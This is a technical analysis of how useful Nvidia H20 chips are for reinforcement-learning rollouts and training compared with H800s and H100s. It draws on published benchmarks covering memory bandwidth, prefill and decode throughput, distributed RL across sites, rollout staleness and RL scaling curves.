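The H20 is 19 per cent faster than the H800 when generating up to 37 texts at once. Beyond that, its output stops growing. The H800 overtakes it at about 44 texts and ends up 6.7 times as fast. Prefill resembles the bottom row because it processes many tokens for each weight it reads.

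Operators prefer large batches for rollouts because no user is waiting for the answer. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that decode often needs batches in the hundreds to reach high throughput. The chips don't have room for that many texts, but if they did, the H20 would be a poor choice.

### Long texts and the design of the model

In the attention step, each new token draws on all the earlier tokens in its text. The model uses stored intermediate results for this, called the text's key-value cache. Each text has its own cache, so decoding many texts together doesn't make this step more efficient.

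The dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models that Zhong and colleagues trained, imply a cache of about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens. After loading the weights, a server with eight H20s has room for about 268 such texts, and one with eight H800s has room for about 219. Either server must read its entire memory to produce the next token of every text, which takes about 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes the H20s about 17 milliseconds, so reading memory remains the limit, and the H20 server produces 22 per cent more tokens because it holds more texts.

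With texts of 1,000 tokens, ten times as many fit in memory. Computing speed then limits the H20s, and the H800 server produces about five times as many tokens as the H20 server. The two servers produce tokens at the same rate when texts are roughly 5,500 tokens long. Real chips fall short of their peak rates, so the exact figure means little, but the calculation shows why the H20 suits long chains of reasoning even in large batches.

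Whether the H20 suits rollouts also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-32B, five attention heads (units that each compare the new token with the earlier ones) share each entry in the cache, so attention requires about five operations per byte. In DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which use multi-head latent attention, 128 heads share one compressed record per token. The chip reads far fewer bytes but performs about 240 operations on each. That is more than six times what the H20 can do in the time it takes to read a byte, but within the H800's limit of 295. Longer texts don't change this ratio, since reading and arithmetic in attention both grow in proportion to the text's length. Memory size still limits how many texts the chip can hold at once.

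Another feature of DeepSeek's models helps the H20. They are mixture-of-experts models, which keep most of their weights in separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Most layers of R1 have 256 such experts and send each token to eight, so an expert receives on average one token in 32. The chips that share a copy of the model must therefore process about 1,200 tokens together for each expert to receive 37. Below that number, reading the experts' weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, which favours a chip with high memory bandwidth, such as the H20. The two features have opposite effects, so you can't tell from a data sheet how well an H20 runs R1.

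### The claim that the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100

The much-repeated figure comes from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), who wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on 9 November that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 in language-model inference. Nvidia had samples but didn't expect to start mass production until the following month, so the figure can't reflect experience with large installations. IFP cited only this article for the figure in April 2025 and left out the condition Somala had attached to it a month earlier, that the chip is handling few texts at once.

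The H20 has 19 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it should lead by about 20 per cent with fewer than 37 texts in a batch, or with a model like Qwen2.5-32B and very long texts. That figure is a poor guide to how a busy chip performs when running a DeepSeek model.

Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that operates H20s on a very large scale, ran DeepSeek-R1 on the chips with prompts of 4,096 tokens (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Together with SGLang*, 2025). A server with eight H20s processed 16,500 tokens a second in prefill and generated 5,700 in decode, which they believed was the best performance anyone had achieved on the H20. Some months earlier, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) had described a similar test on 96 H100s by developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program. With prompts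 of 2,000 tokens, each server of eight H100s processed 52,300 tokens a second in prefill and generated 22,300 in decode.

By these figures an H20 has about 26 per cent of an H100's speed in decode, the phase it is supposed to be good at, and about 32 per cent in prefill. The comparison is loose. The H20s worked with longer prompts, which make each output token slower to produce, and Ant Group also had to keep the delay between tokens short for its users. But the H20 engineers had newer software and had tuned it for this chip. These differences may explain part of the gap, but correcting for them is unlikely to raise the H20 from a quarter of the H100's speed to 20 per cent above it.

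The H20 does better at prefill than its data sheet suggests, since it has only 15 per cent of the H100's processing power. R1 uses roughly 37 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, the H20s reached about half their 8-bit peak and the H100s about a quarter of theirs. A slower processor is easier to keep busy, so comparing peak rates somewhat understates the H20's relative performance.

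Zhang and colleagues also show where the H20 reaches its limit. Each chip produced 423 tokens a second with 12 texts per chip, 675 with 32, and 714 with 48, so the last 50 per cent increase in texts raised output by only 6 per cent. They saw the same limit with speculative decoding, in which a small add-on predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks these draft tokens in parallel, using processing power that would otherwise be idle. At one text per chip, using four draft tokens instead of two raised output from 43 to 52 tokens a second. At 32 texts per chip, it reduced output from 675 to 554, because the H20 had no processing power left for checking wrong predictions. An operator generating rollouts who doesn't mind delays could use still larger batches, but would gain little on an H20.

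LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that a server with a 141-gigabyte version of the H20 wrote 271 tokens a second when it handled a single text, compared with 384 reported for the B300, a chip one generation newer. So the H20 still does well when one user wants a fast answer. The same kind of server wrote 4,670 tokens a second when it handled many texts at once.

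### Rollouts on H20s and H800s

Rollouts differ from serving customers in ways that could help the H20. The chains of reasoning are long and vary widely in length, so towards the end of an iteration only a few of the longest texts are still being generated. The batch is then smaller, and memory bandwidth matters more. Three groups of researchers have compared the chips directly on rollouts.

Zhong and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company StepFun trained a 7-billion-parameter model on coding and maths questions. They compared using H800s for everything with using 32 H20s in another data centre to generate the rollouts and H800s to update the policy. The second arrangement had 1.23 to 1.31 times the throughput per unit of hardware cost. Each question required one long answer, up to 20,000 tokens in the hardest setting, so nearly all the rollout work was decode. The gain depends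 on price as much as speed, and the researchers assumed that an H800 costs 2.85 times as much as an H20. At that price ratio, an H20 is worth buying for rollouts if it does more than 35% of an H800's work.

*AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares H20s with H800s on maths problems, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many rollout tokens per dollar, which implies that it was about 95% as fast as an H800. However, the paper lists its H800s' memory bandwidth as 2 terabytes a second, well below the standard server version's 3.35. If rollout speed is proportional to bandwidth, an H20 would be only about 57% as fast as a standard H800.

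For policy updates, the H800 was the better value. It processed 3.12 times as many training tokens per dollar, so replacing one H800 would take about nine H20s, rather than the five you would expect judging by the peak rates that Yan and colleagues list. They attribute part of this gap to the difficulty of spreading training over many weak chips. With the same budget, a cluster of only H20s took more than twice as long as a mixture of the two chips. A company that receives H20s therefore has good reason to keep its better chips for the trainer pool.

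The most informative comparison is in *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Alibaba. It compares six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same, running Qwen3-8B with room for 32,000 tokens of text. In GEM-Math, a set of maths problems, the model reasons at length and finishes in fewer than five turns, so decode takes most of the time. The H20s were faster, taking 49% to 79% as long as the H800s, depending on the batch size. In FrozenLake, a game in which the model steers a figure across a frozen lake, a rollout lasts 20 to 100 turns and prefill takes most of the time. The H800s were faster, taking 53% to 98% as long as the H20s.

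Six H20s have 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of two H800s but only 0.45 times their processing power. If speed in the maths task had depended on bandwidth alone, the H20s would have taken 0.28 times as long as the H800s. They took much longer than that, even though this was their best result. In the game, the H800s took 0.53 times as long as the H20s, which is much closer to the 0.45 expected if speed had depended on processing power alone.

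The H20s did better on maths in the larger batches, though the simple calculation for weights predicts the opposite. Memory size probably explains this. After each chip loads its own copy of the model, six H20s have about 480 gigabytes left for key-value caches, while two H800s have about 128. In a batch of 192 rollouts, the H800s would run out of space much sooner and have to process many of the texts later.

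Gao and colleagues then tested a mixture of tasks, using 32 H800s for the policy updates throughout. For the rollouts they tried 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and 64 H800s with 24 H20s, all at about the same cost. The H20s alone were the slowest. The combination, which sent maths and simple games to the H20s and the remaining tasks to the H800s, was 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20s alone and 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s alone. So H20s are useful for rollouts if their owner can choose the tasks, but they aren't a good substitute for H800s for every task.

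Companies already use the chip in this way. In *Weave*, a paper from the same university and Alibaba, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a test cluster with 328 H20s for rollouts and 328 H800s for policy updates, a division they regard as standard in production. They also found that this division can waste the savings from cheaper chips. When rollouts and updates had to take turns, each pool sat idle while the other worked, and the cluster cost $940 an hour, compared with $710 for a setup that ran both on the same chips. Letting several training jobs alternate between the pools removed most of this waste.

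### Why long agentic tasks suit the H20 less

The maths problems in these tests resemble the tasks developers first used to train reasoning models. In much of the newer work, which is agentic, the model acts in an environment over many turns, for example by editing files and running programs. After each action, the model has to read new text from the environment, such as an error message or the contents of a file, before continuing. Gao and colleagues report that a rollout in SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, takes 30 to 50 turns.

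Suppose each of 40 turns adds 500 tokens from the environment and 100 tokens generated by the model. If the chip reprocessed the whole history at every turn, it would process nearly half a million input tokens to generate 4,000. Prefix caching avoids most of this work by keeping the key-value cache between turns, so the chip processes only new tokens. Even then, it processes 20,000 input tokens to generate 4,000. Gao and colleagues used prefix caching in their comparison, and the H800s still outperformed the H20s on the game with many turns.

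The caches also take up memory while the model waits for its environment. An operator who deletes them to make room for other rollouts has to repeat the prefill. In disaggregated RL, a cache computed with the old weights no longer matches the model after a policy update. The software that Gao and colleagues built recomputes the caches of all unfinished rollouts whenever new weights arrive. This adds prefill to long single answers as well as agentic tasks.

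A company with both H800s and H20s can split each rollout between them, running prefill on the H800s and decode on the H20s. Gao and colleagues tried this on software tasks. For Qwen3-32B, in which every token uses all the weights, the split made rollouts only 3 to 5 per cent faster than keeping the two phases together. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the gain was 11 to 21 per cent. The split gives H20s a use in agentic training, but it occupies H800s that the company may also want for policy updates.

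Some agentic tasks have few turns, and a model can reason at length before each action. In Alibaba's production clusters, tasks take either fewer than five turns or more than ten. One large training job, on more than 3,000 GPUs, included tasks that averaged from 1 to 48 turns and answers of up to 46,000 tokens. The H20's value therefore depends on which tasks a developer chooses, and declines if training moves towards long interactions with short replies. Agentic rollouts also spend some of their time on the environments, which a better GPU does not speed up.

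### What 100,000 H20s would add

The comparison of six H20s with two H800s lets us convert an inflow of H20s into H800-equivalents, the number of H800s that would do the same work in the same time. If six H20s finish in 0.49 of the time that two H800s need, each H20 does 2 / (6 × 0.49) = 0.68 of an H800's work. If they need 0.79 of the time, each does 0.42. On the prefill-heavy game, the H800s needed 0.53 to 0.98 of the H20s' time, so each H20 does 0.18 (2 × 0.53 / 6) to 0.33 (2 × 0.98 / 6) of an H800's work.

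| Basis of comparison | One H20 in H800s | 100,000 H20s in H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak processing power | 0.15 | 15,000 |
| Prefill-heavy rollouts | 0.18–0.33 | 18,000–33,000 |
| Decode-heavy rollouts | 0.42–0.68 | 42,000–68,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 119,000 |

Chip counts and total bandwidth greatly overstate what H20s contribute to rollouts, while processing power understates it, by a factor of three to four and a half for decode-heavy work. At the assumed price, an H20 is better value than an H800 for decode-heavy rollouts and worse for prefill-heavy ones, because the threshold of 0.35 lies between the two ranges. Price matters less to a company that can't buy more H800s. If such a company already owns 10,000 H800s, 100,000 H20s would add about two to three times its existing capacity on prefill-heavy rollouts and four to seven times on decode-heavy ones.

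These ranges come from testing one 8-billion-parameter model on two tasks, and they assume that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. The other rollout comparisons also used small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the evidence for these is mixed. R1's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, fit in the 768 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H20s, but not in the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H800s. However, when engineers served R1 to many users, the H20 produced only about a quarter of the H100's output in decode. If that ratio also held for rollouts, 100,000 H20s would equal about 26,000 H800s, even on work that is mostly decode. For a model with DeepSeek's form of attention, an estimate near the lower end of the table is therefore safer than the 42,000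 to 68,000 from the maths test.

The H200 keeps the H100's full processor, so it does not have the H20's weakness. Its processing power and memory bandwidth balance at 206 operations per byte. It reads memory 20 per cent faster than the standard H20 and has 6.7 times the processing power, so it should be faster in both prefill and decode. It has the same processing power as an H800 and 43 per cent more bandwidth, so 100,000 H200s are equivalent to between 100,000 and 143,000 H800s for rollouts of either kind. Matching them on the prefill-heavy game would take at least 300,000 H20s, and perhaps more than 550,000.

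## Whether the work can do without a large cluster

A shipment of H20s is most useful if the chips can start work wherever their owner installs them. Pretraining doesn't allow this, because every chip needs the averaged gradient before it can begin the next step. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, and its published batch size and training time imply about 20 seconds per step. At two bytes per number, one set of gradients for V3's 671 billion parameters is 1.34 terabytes, which would take 134 seconds to send over an 80-gigabit-per-second line. If DeepSeek had split the run between two sites connected by such a line and exchanged full gradients at every step, the chips would have been idle most of the time. Some methods exchange gradients less often, but researchers have tried them mainly on smaller models.

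In disaggregated RL, only the trainer pool exchanges gradients. The generating chips need new weights once per update and send back very little. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, no exchange between the model and an environment exceeded 2.7 megabytes, and the average exchange added 0.02 seconds.

Each group of generating chips works independently, so an operator can add a group during a run. In a test that began with 32 GPUs, Zhong and colleagues' software twice added an eight-GPU server to the rollout pool as the answers grew longer, without interrupting training. Enlarging the trainer pool would have required a restart. New chips that only generate answers can therefore join an existing run within one iteration of being ready.

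### Sending the weights

A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, at one byte per parameter. An 80-gigabit-per-second line needs at least 100 seconds to send it, or 200 seconds at two bytes per parameter. An iteration of RL on a large model usually takes many minutes, so either delay is tolerable.

In the two-site test by Zhong and colleagues, a dedicated 80-gigabit-per-second line joined the H20s to the H800s. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and at two bytes each its weights take about a second and a half to send. For a 72-billion-parameter model, they state that the transfer takes less than 10 seconds, or under 2 per cent of an iteration. They don't say how many bytes per parameter they assumed. The transfer would take 7.2 seconds at one byte and 14.4 at two, so their figure is possible at one byte but not at two. If 10 seconds is 2 per cent of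 an iteration, though, 14.4 seconds is still only about 3 per cent.

Transfers can be far slower in practice than the network's bandwidth allows. Gao and colleagues connected their H800 and H20 clusters with 200-gigabit Ethernet, which could in theory carry the 61 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model in 2.4 seconds. Copying the weights from the trainer pool to a storage server took 127 seconds, about 50 times as long. Loading them from the server onto the generating chips took another 30 seconds.

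The generating chips kept working while the trainer pool copied the weights to the server, and they waited for only 9.6 of the 30 seconds of fetching. If all work had stopped during these transfers, each update would have caused a 157-second pause. Across three model sizes, overlapping the transfers with other work made whole iterations 1.10 to 1.16 times as fast.

This works only if the transfer is shorter than the iteration. At the speed of the 127-second copy, a trillion parameters at one byte each would take 35 minutes to send. That would fit into the 90-minute slowest iteration of a large production run at Alibaba, but not into the six-minute iterations that Gao and colleagues measured with an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer training a very large model over long distances would therefore need better transfer software as well as a fast line. On slower lines, sending weights also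 takes a noticeable share of the training time. It took 13.5 per cent for Yan and colleagues, who had 12 gigabits a second between their H20s and H800s, compared with 1.9 per cent when they used only H800s.

Sending a terabyte of weights to roughly 500 sites, the number in IFP's calculation about the supercomputer rule, would take 14 hours over an 80-gigabit-per-second line if the sites received them one after another. If every site that has the weights passes them on to another, the number of sites that have them doubles every 100 seconds, and all 500 can have them in about 15 minutes.

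Wu and colleagues send one copy of the model's weights between clusters, then distribute it over the fast local network. With eight GPUs on each side, this was about eight times as fast as having each receiving GPU fetch its own copy. They report sending a 32-billion-parameter model in 3.9 seconds over a 20-gigabit link. At two bytes per parameter, one such link would need about 26 seconds, so several links probably worked in parallel.

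### Learning from out-of-date rollouts

Generating chips that keep working during a transfer use old weights. Suppose the trainer pool has just finished version 10 of the model. The generating chips write the next batch of rollouts with version 9, and the trainer pool uses that batch to improve version 10, so the rollouts have a staleness of one.

The model learns less from stale rollouts. If version 9 of the model gave a token a probability of 0.20 and version 10 gives it 0.26, the ratio in the policy update is 1.3 before the update begins. This is past the usual limit of 1.2, so a successful rollout no longer makes the token more probable. As rollouts become more stale, more tokens have ratios far from 1, and training can become unstable.

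Developers therefore set a bound on staleness. The software built by Gao and colleagues discards any rollout begun by a version of the model older than the bound allows. They tried bounds from one to six. Looser bounds wasted fewer rollouts but made iterations at most 1.22 times as fast. With a bound of two, a 32-billion-parameter model improved faster at first than with a bound of one, but took longer to reach the target score. Gao and colleagues chose a bound of one. Zhong and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a staleness of one, and its rewards rose almost exactly as they did without any staleness.

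*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that many other systems use the same setting. It describes the speed of improvement as the number of rollouts the system processes per hour multiplied by the amount the model learns from each. Allowing more staleness increases the number of rollouts per hour by less and less, while the amount learned from each keeps falling. Chips at distant sites can therefore work with a delay of about one iteration, but not with a delay of many.

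Tian and colleagues also reuse recent rollouts for more than one update. Reusing a fixed share of the previous batch slowed learning and produced a worse model. On clusters of up to 128 GPUs, they processed training data up to 2.06 times as fast as existing systems, with no loss of quality, by choosing the old rollouts carefully and moving chips between generating and training. If this method also works for frontier models, it will reduce the value of an H20 shipment, because developers would need fewer new rollouts for each update and the shortage would shift towards chips in the trainer pool.

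Wu and colleagues reject stale rollouts altogether. They say production teams have settled on on-policy training, in which every rollout comes from the current version of the model, because staleness makes models less accurate and training less stable. But Gao and colleagues, who also work with Alibaba, describe a large production run there that allowed some staleness, with a bound of one.

On-policy training leaves chips idle, and Wu and colleagues reduced that idle time by letting several runs share the two pools. When they replayed two weeks of real demand, consisting of 200 runs, on two clusters in different places, the runs needed at most 152 H800s and 216 H20s at any time. Giving every run its own chips required 328 of each. In smaller tests, sharing made each run 1.6 to 9.8 per cent slower. A company that insists on on-policy training can therefore still keep its H20s and H800s in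 different places, but sharing lets it do more runs without speeding up any single one.

Using different chips for generating and training causes another, smaller error. Chips round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order differs between types of chip and between the programs used for generating and for training. The same weights might give a token a probability of 0.200 on an H20 and 0.204 on an H800, making the ratio 1.02 instead of 1. The effect resembles slight staleness, but on-policy training doesn't remove it.

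Wu and colleagues avoid adding to this error by never moving an unfinished rollout to a different type of chip. They also trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on H800s, generating the rollouts on H20s in some runs and on H800s in others. Over 60 steps, the rewards differed by no more than random variation. The mismatch between these two chips therefore seems harmless in short runs, unsurprisingly, since both belong to the Hopper generation. A mismatch could matter more in a mixture-of-experts model, where a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, or if Huawei chips generated the rollouts for Nvidia trainers.

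### Runs over long distances

Intellect-2 remains the clearest case of RL over the public internet. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an existing Alibaba reasoning model. Contributors around the world generated rollouts on their own GPUs, while a central trainer pool updated the policy. Relay servers took about 14 minutes to deliver the weights for each update, according to the company's 2025 technical report. Intellect-2 scored only slightly higher than QwQ-32B on maths and coding tests.

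Prime Intellect promotes distributed training, but it chose a single cluster of 512 H200s to train the much larger Intellect-3, which has 106 billion parameters. A single cluster is simpler to operate if the chips are available, so this choice doesn't show that the run would have been impossible across distant sites.

The two-cluster test by Wu and colleagues used more chips but divided them among many runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters. Alibaba's production run was larger still, using more than 3,000 GPUs for a week to train a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters, in what Gao and colleagues describe as one cluster. That run is good evidence that using separate pools of chips for generation and training works at scale. There is no comparable evidence for a model of that size with the pools in different cities, though the arithmetic of the weight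 transfer gives no reason to expect failure.

Chinese companies' chips are often scattered and of several types, as An Lin observed of the supposed 10,000-GPU clusters. In *HetRL*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that Zhong and colleagues' software would not suit such a collection, because it requires all the generating chips to be of one type and in one data centre. Their own program searches for a good way to divide the work among mixed chips and networks, and achieved 3.17 times the throughput of existing systems on average and 9.17 times at best. Because those systems were designed for uniform clusters, the comparison shows how badly ordinary software handles scattered chips, but leaves open whether scattered chips can match a uniform cluster.

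### The chips that have to stay together

The trainer pool remains a tightly coupled cluster, and memory sets its minimum size. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the running averages that guide each update. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 terabytes, which would fill 200 H800s and leave no room for intermediate results. The generating chips need fast links only within small groups. At one byte per parameter, each copy of the same model needs two servers of eight H20s.

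More rollouts also require more trainers. Alibaba's production run used one training GPU for every five generating GPUs, though Gao and colleagues don't say which types of chip these were. For rollouts, 100,000 H20s do the work of 18,000 to 68,000 H800s, depending on the task. If both groups in Alibaba's run had chips like the H800, the same ratio would call for about 3,600 to 13,600 H800s for training. These figures are illustrative, but even the lower one is well above the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek pretrained V3.

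The ratio may overstate or understate how many training chips are needed. The training chips in Alibaba's run spent up to 62 per cent of an iteration waiting for rollouts, so fewer of them might have been enough. But if the generating chips were H20s and the training chips were H800s, the ratio would apply directly to the chip counts, and 100,000 H20s would need 20,000 H800s.

The measurements by Yan and colleagues allow another estimate, because they give the cost per token of generating on H20s and of training on H800s. Dividing each cost by the chip's hourly price gives the time the chip spends on a token. By this measure, one H800 can train on the output of only 3.5 to 3.9 H20s. The H800s in their tests were slower than the standard server version, which could probably keep up with about five H20s.

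| Basis | H20s per H800 trainer | H800 trainers for 100,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ratio, prefill-heavy rollouts | 15–28 | 3,600–6,600 |
| Alibaba's ratio, decode-heavy rollouts | 7–12 | 8,400–13,600 |
| Yan and colleagues, maths problems | 3.5–3.9 | 26,000–28,000 |
| Wu and colleagues, highest use of each pool | 1.4 | 70,000 |

Prefill-heavy tasks need fewer trainers because the H20s complete fewer rollouts in the same time. The last row is probably too high for a large run, because it comes from many small on-policy runs whose trainers still had idle time and whose two pools may not have been busiest at the same moment. The third row deserves more weight because its chip types are known and its task suits H20s best. It suggests that the estimate from Alibaba's ratio is more likely too low than too high for maths training on small models. Long agentic tasks would lower the number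 because the model spends much more time on them per training token.

These H800s can be split among several clusters. Alibaba's run used about 500 chips for training and 2,500 for generating rollouts. If all of those chips were H800s, 100,000 H20s could supply the rollouts for 7 to 27 runs of that size, each with its own pool of 500 training chips. The pools wouldn't exchange gradients, so they could be in different cities. A company could therefore absorb a large inflow of chips without building a cluster as large as DeepSeek's.

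Demand for separate runs is strong. In the production clusters that Wu and colleagues studied, the number of RL jobs rose from 5,000 in April 2025 to more than 14,000 in September. Many of these jobs were small, and developers can use them to compare methods or train specialised models. But 27 separate runs don't improve one model 27 times as fast. Using all the chips for a single run is also limited. Zhong and colleagues found that adding chips soon stopped shortening the rollout phase, because an extra group of chips can't speed up an answer that another group is already generating. The extra chips can only produce more rollouts for each update, so their value depends on how much the model learns from larger batches.

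### Moving H800s from users to training

A company can enlarge its trainer pool by using H20s to serve its customers. The company in the earlier example has 10,000 H800s, half for training and half for serving, receives 100,000 H20s, and has a model similar to DeepSeek's R1. When serving many users, an H20 generated about a quarter as much text as an H100, which has the same processing power and memory bandwidth as an H800. About 20,000 H20s could therefore replace the 5,000 H800s that serve customers, freeing those H800s for training.

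Suppose the company trains on maths problems, where an H20 does up to 68% of an H800's work, and that it needs one trainer for every five H800-equivalents of rollouts.

| | Without the exchange | With the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| H800s in trainer pools | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| H20s serving customers | 0 | 20,000 |
| H20s generating rollouts | 37,000 | 73,500 |
| H20s left over | 63,000 | 6,500 |

Without the exchange, the trainers can't keep up with most of the new chips. Using a fifth of the H20s to serve customers doubles the RL the company can do. In this case the total-compute view is right about the first 20,000 H20s, which are worth most as replacements for better chips. The development view is right about most of the others.

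The result depends on how many H20s each trainer can handle. With the ratio from Yan and colleagues' measurements, 10,000 trainers could handle only about 37,000 H20s. The exchange would still double the amount of RL but leave 43,000 H20s for other work. On the most prefill-heavy tasks, the original 5,000 trainers could already handle more than 100,000 H20s. The company would then gain nothing from a larger trainer pool, though it could use the freed H800s to generate the rollouts that H20s handle badly.

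H800s that serve customers may also be spread over many data centres. The company would have to bring them together for pretraining, but a few hundred are enough for an RL trainer pool, so the company could use many of them where they are if the network within each site is fast enough to exchange gradients.

### Training on H20s alone

A developer without H800s would have to use H20s for training too. The H20 can do this, since it runs the same software as other Hopper chips and has fast links. Yan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters entirely on H20s. Training on a token took 2.3 to 2.5 times as much chip time as generating it. To keep the two in balance, a developer with 100,000 H20s would have to use about 70,000 for training, leaving about 30,000 to generate rollouts. The training chips would need the fast networks that the RL route was supposed to make unnecessary.

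The evidence that anyone has pretrained a large model on H20s is weaker. It consists mainly of IFP's inference that Tencent used them to pretrain Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model released in November 2024. The timing fits the chip's arrival in China earlier that year, but the inference doesn't establish how many H20s Tencent used, for how long, or whether it did all of the pretraining on them.

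Tencent could feasibly have trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. The model uses 52 billion parameters per token, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Running at 40 per cent of their peak rate, 10,000 H20s would have finished in about six weeks, as would about 1,500 H800s. In tests by Yan and colleagues, it took nine H20s instead of five to replace an H800. A similar drop in efficiency would have extended the six weeks to about two and a half months.

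So Leicht's premise that H20s can't be used to pretrain a competitive base model is too strong as a technical claim. At nine H20s to one H800, repeating DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take about 18,000 H20s, a small part of the 1.3 million on order in April 2025. But they would have to be in one tightly coupled cluster. A company that already has a good base model and a few thousand H800s can use its H20s without building such a cluster.

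## How much capability more reinforcement learning buys

A company that uses its new H20s for RL on its existing base model will get a better model, but each further increase in rollouts will improve it less. If the improvements shrink quickly, most of 100,000 H20s would soon be of little use for training. The gain also depends heavily on how much RL the company was already doing, since a tenfold increase takes little compute when the starting amount is small.

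### The curve of a single training run

Researchers have long been able to predict how pretraining improves with computing power. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar rule for RL. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200, a chip one generation newer than Hopper. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and regularly had the model attempt each one 16 times to measure its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct.

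After the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing power used for RL so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the resulting pass rate. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited computing power. C_mid is the computing power at which the pass rate has risen halfway from R₀ to A. B determines how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

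For their largest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The table shows the share of the possible gain reached at each stage, calculated from these values. The last row extrapolates to ten times the GPU-hours of the actual run.

| GPU-hours of RL | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 20,000 | 74% |
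| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.9% |

Increasing the run from 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours therefore adds 72 per cent of the possible gain, while increasing it from 100,000 to 1 million adds about 2 per cent. The same number of extra chips could improve a model a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many GPU-hours the run already uses.

Early results predicted later ones well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data, the usual formula for pretraining, wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. When the researchers repeated a smaller run three times, the ceilings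 varied by at most 0.015 either way. These predictions cover only a doubling or tripling of computing power, and a large chip inflow could mean a much larger increase.

Shorter runs are less informative. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B for 200 updates and fitted the results with both an S-curve, which levels off, and a formula with no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points. The two matched the results almost equally well. When the researchers extended training to nearly twice the computing power, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling, while one trained on maths and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for maths.

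### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling applies to one combination of model, tasks and training method. When Khatri and colleagues let the 8-billion-parameter model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, its ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, although it learned more slowly at first. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 rollouts per update produced the same rise in the ceiling but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 10,900. In runs with small batches, scores on separate tests stopped improving early, while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising.

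A company with many new chips can therefore use them productively by running larger batches. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on two models of that name, describes batches of about 25,000 rollouts per update, about twelve times as large as the biggest in these experiments. In early tests, the models learned less efficiently from larger batches, so before the main RL run Xiaomi changed the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

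The small rounding mismatch between the generating and training programs can lower the ceiling. In an early version of their method, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer. With their finished method, the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped Llama 4 Scout. Wu and colleagues tested their mix of H20s and H800s for only 60 steps, whereas the longest run here had 7,400, so a company planning a long run on mixed chips should check for this problem.

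The results on staleness are more encouraging for chips at distant sites. Khatri and colleagues let the trainer pool get up to eight updates ahead of the generating chips, and this worked as well as a limit of four. Gao and colleagues had chosen a limit of one. One likely reason for the difference is that Khatri and colleagues sent new weights to the generating chips as soon as they were ready, even mid-rollout, so that much of each text came from recent weights.

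These ceilings all apply to problems like those in training. Training on harder or different tasks would start a new curve, if the developer can obtain them.

### The argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In November 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL would soon stop giving large gains for little compute. He began with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord concluded that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference-time compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

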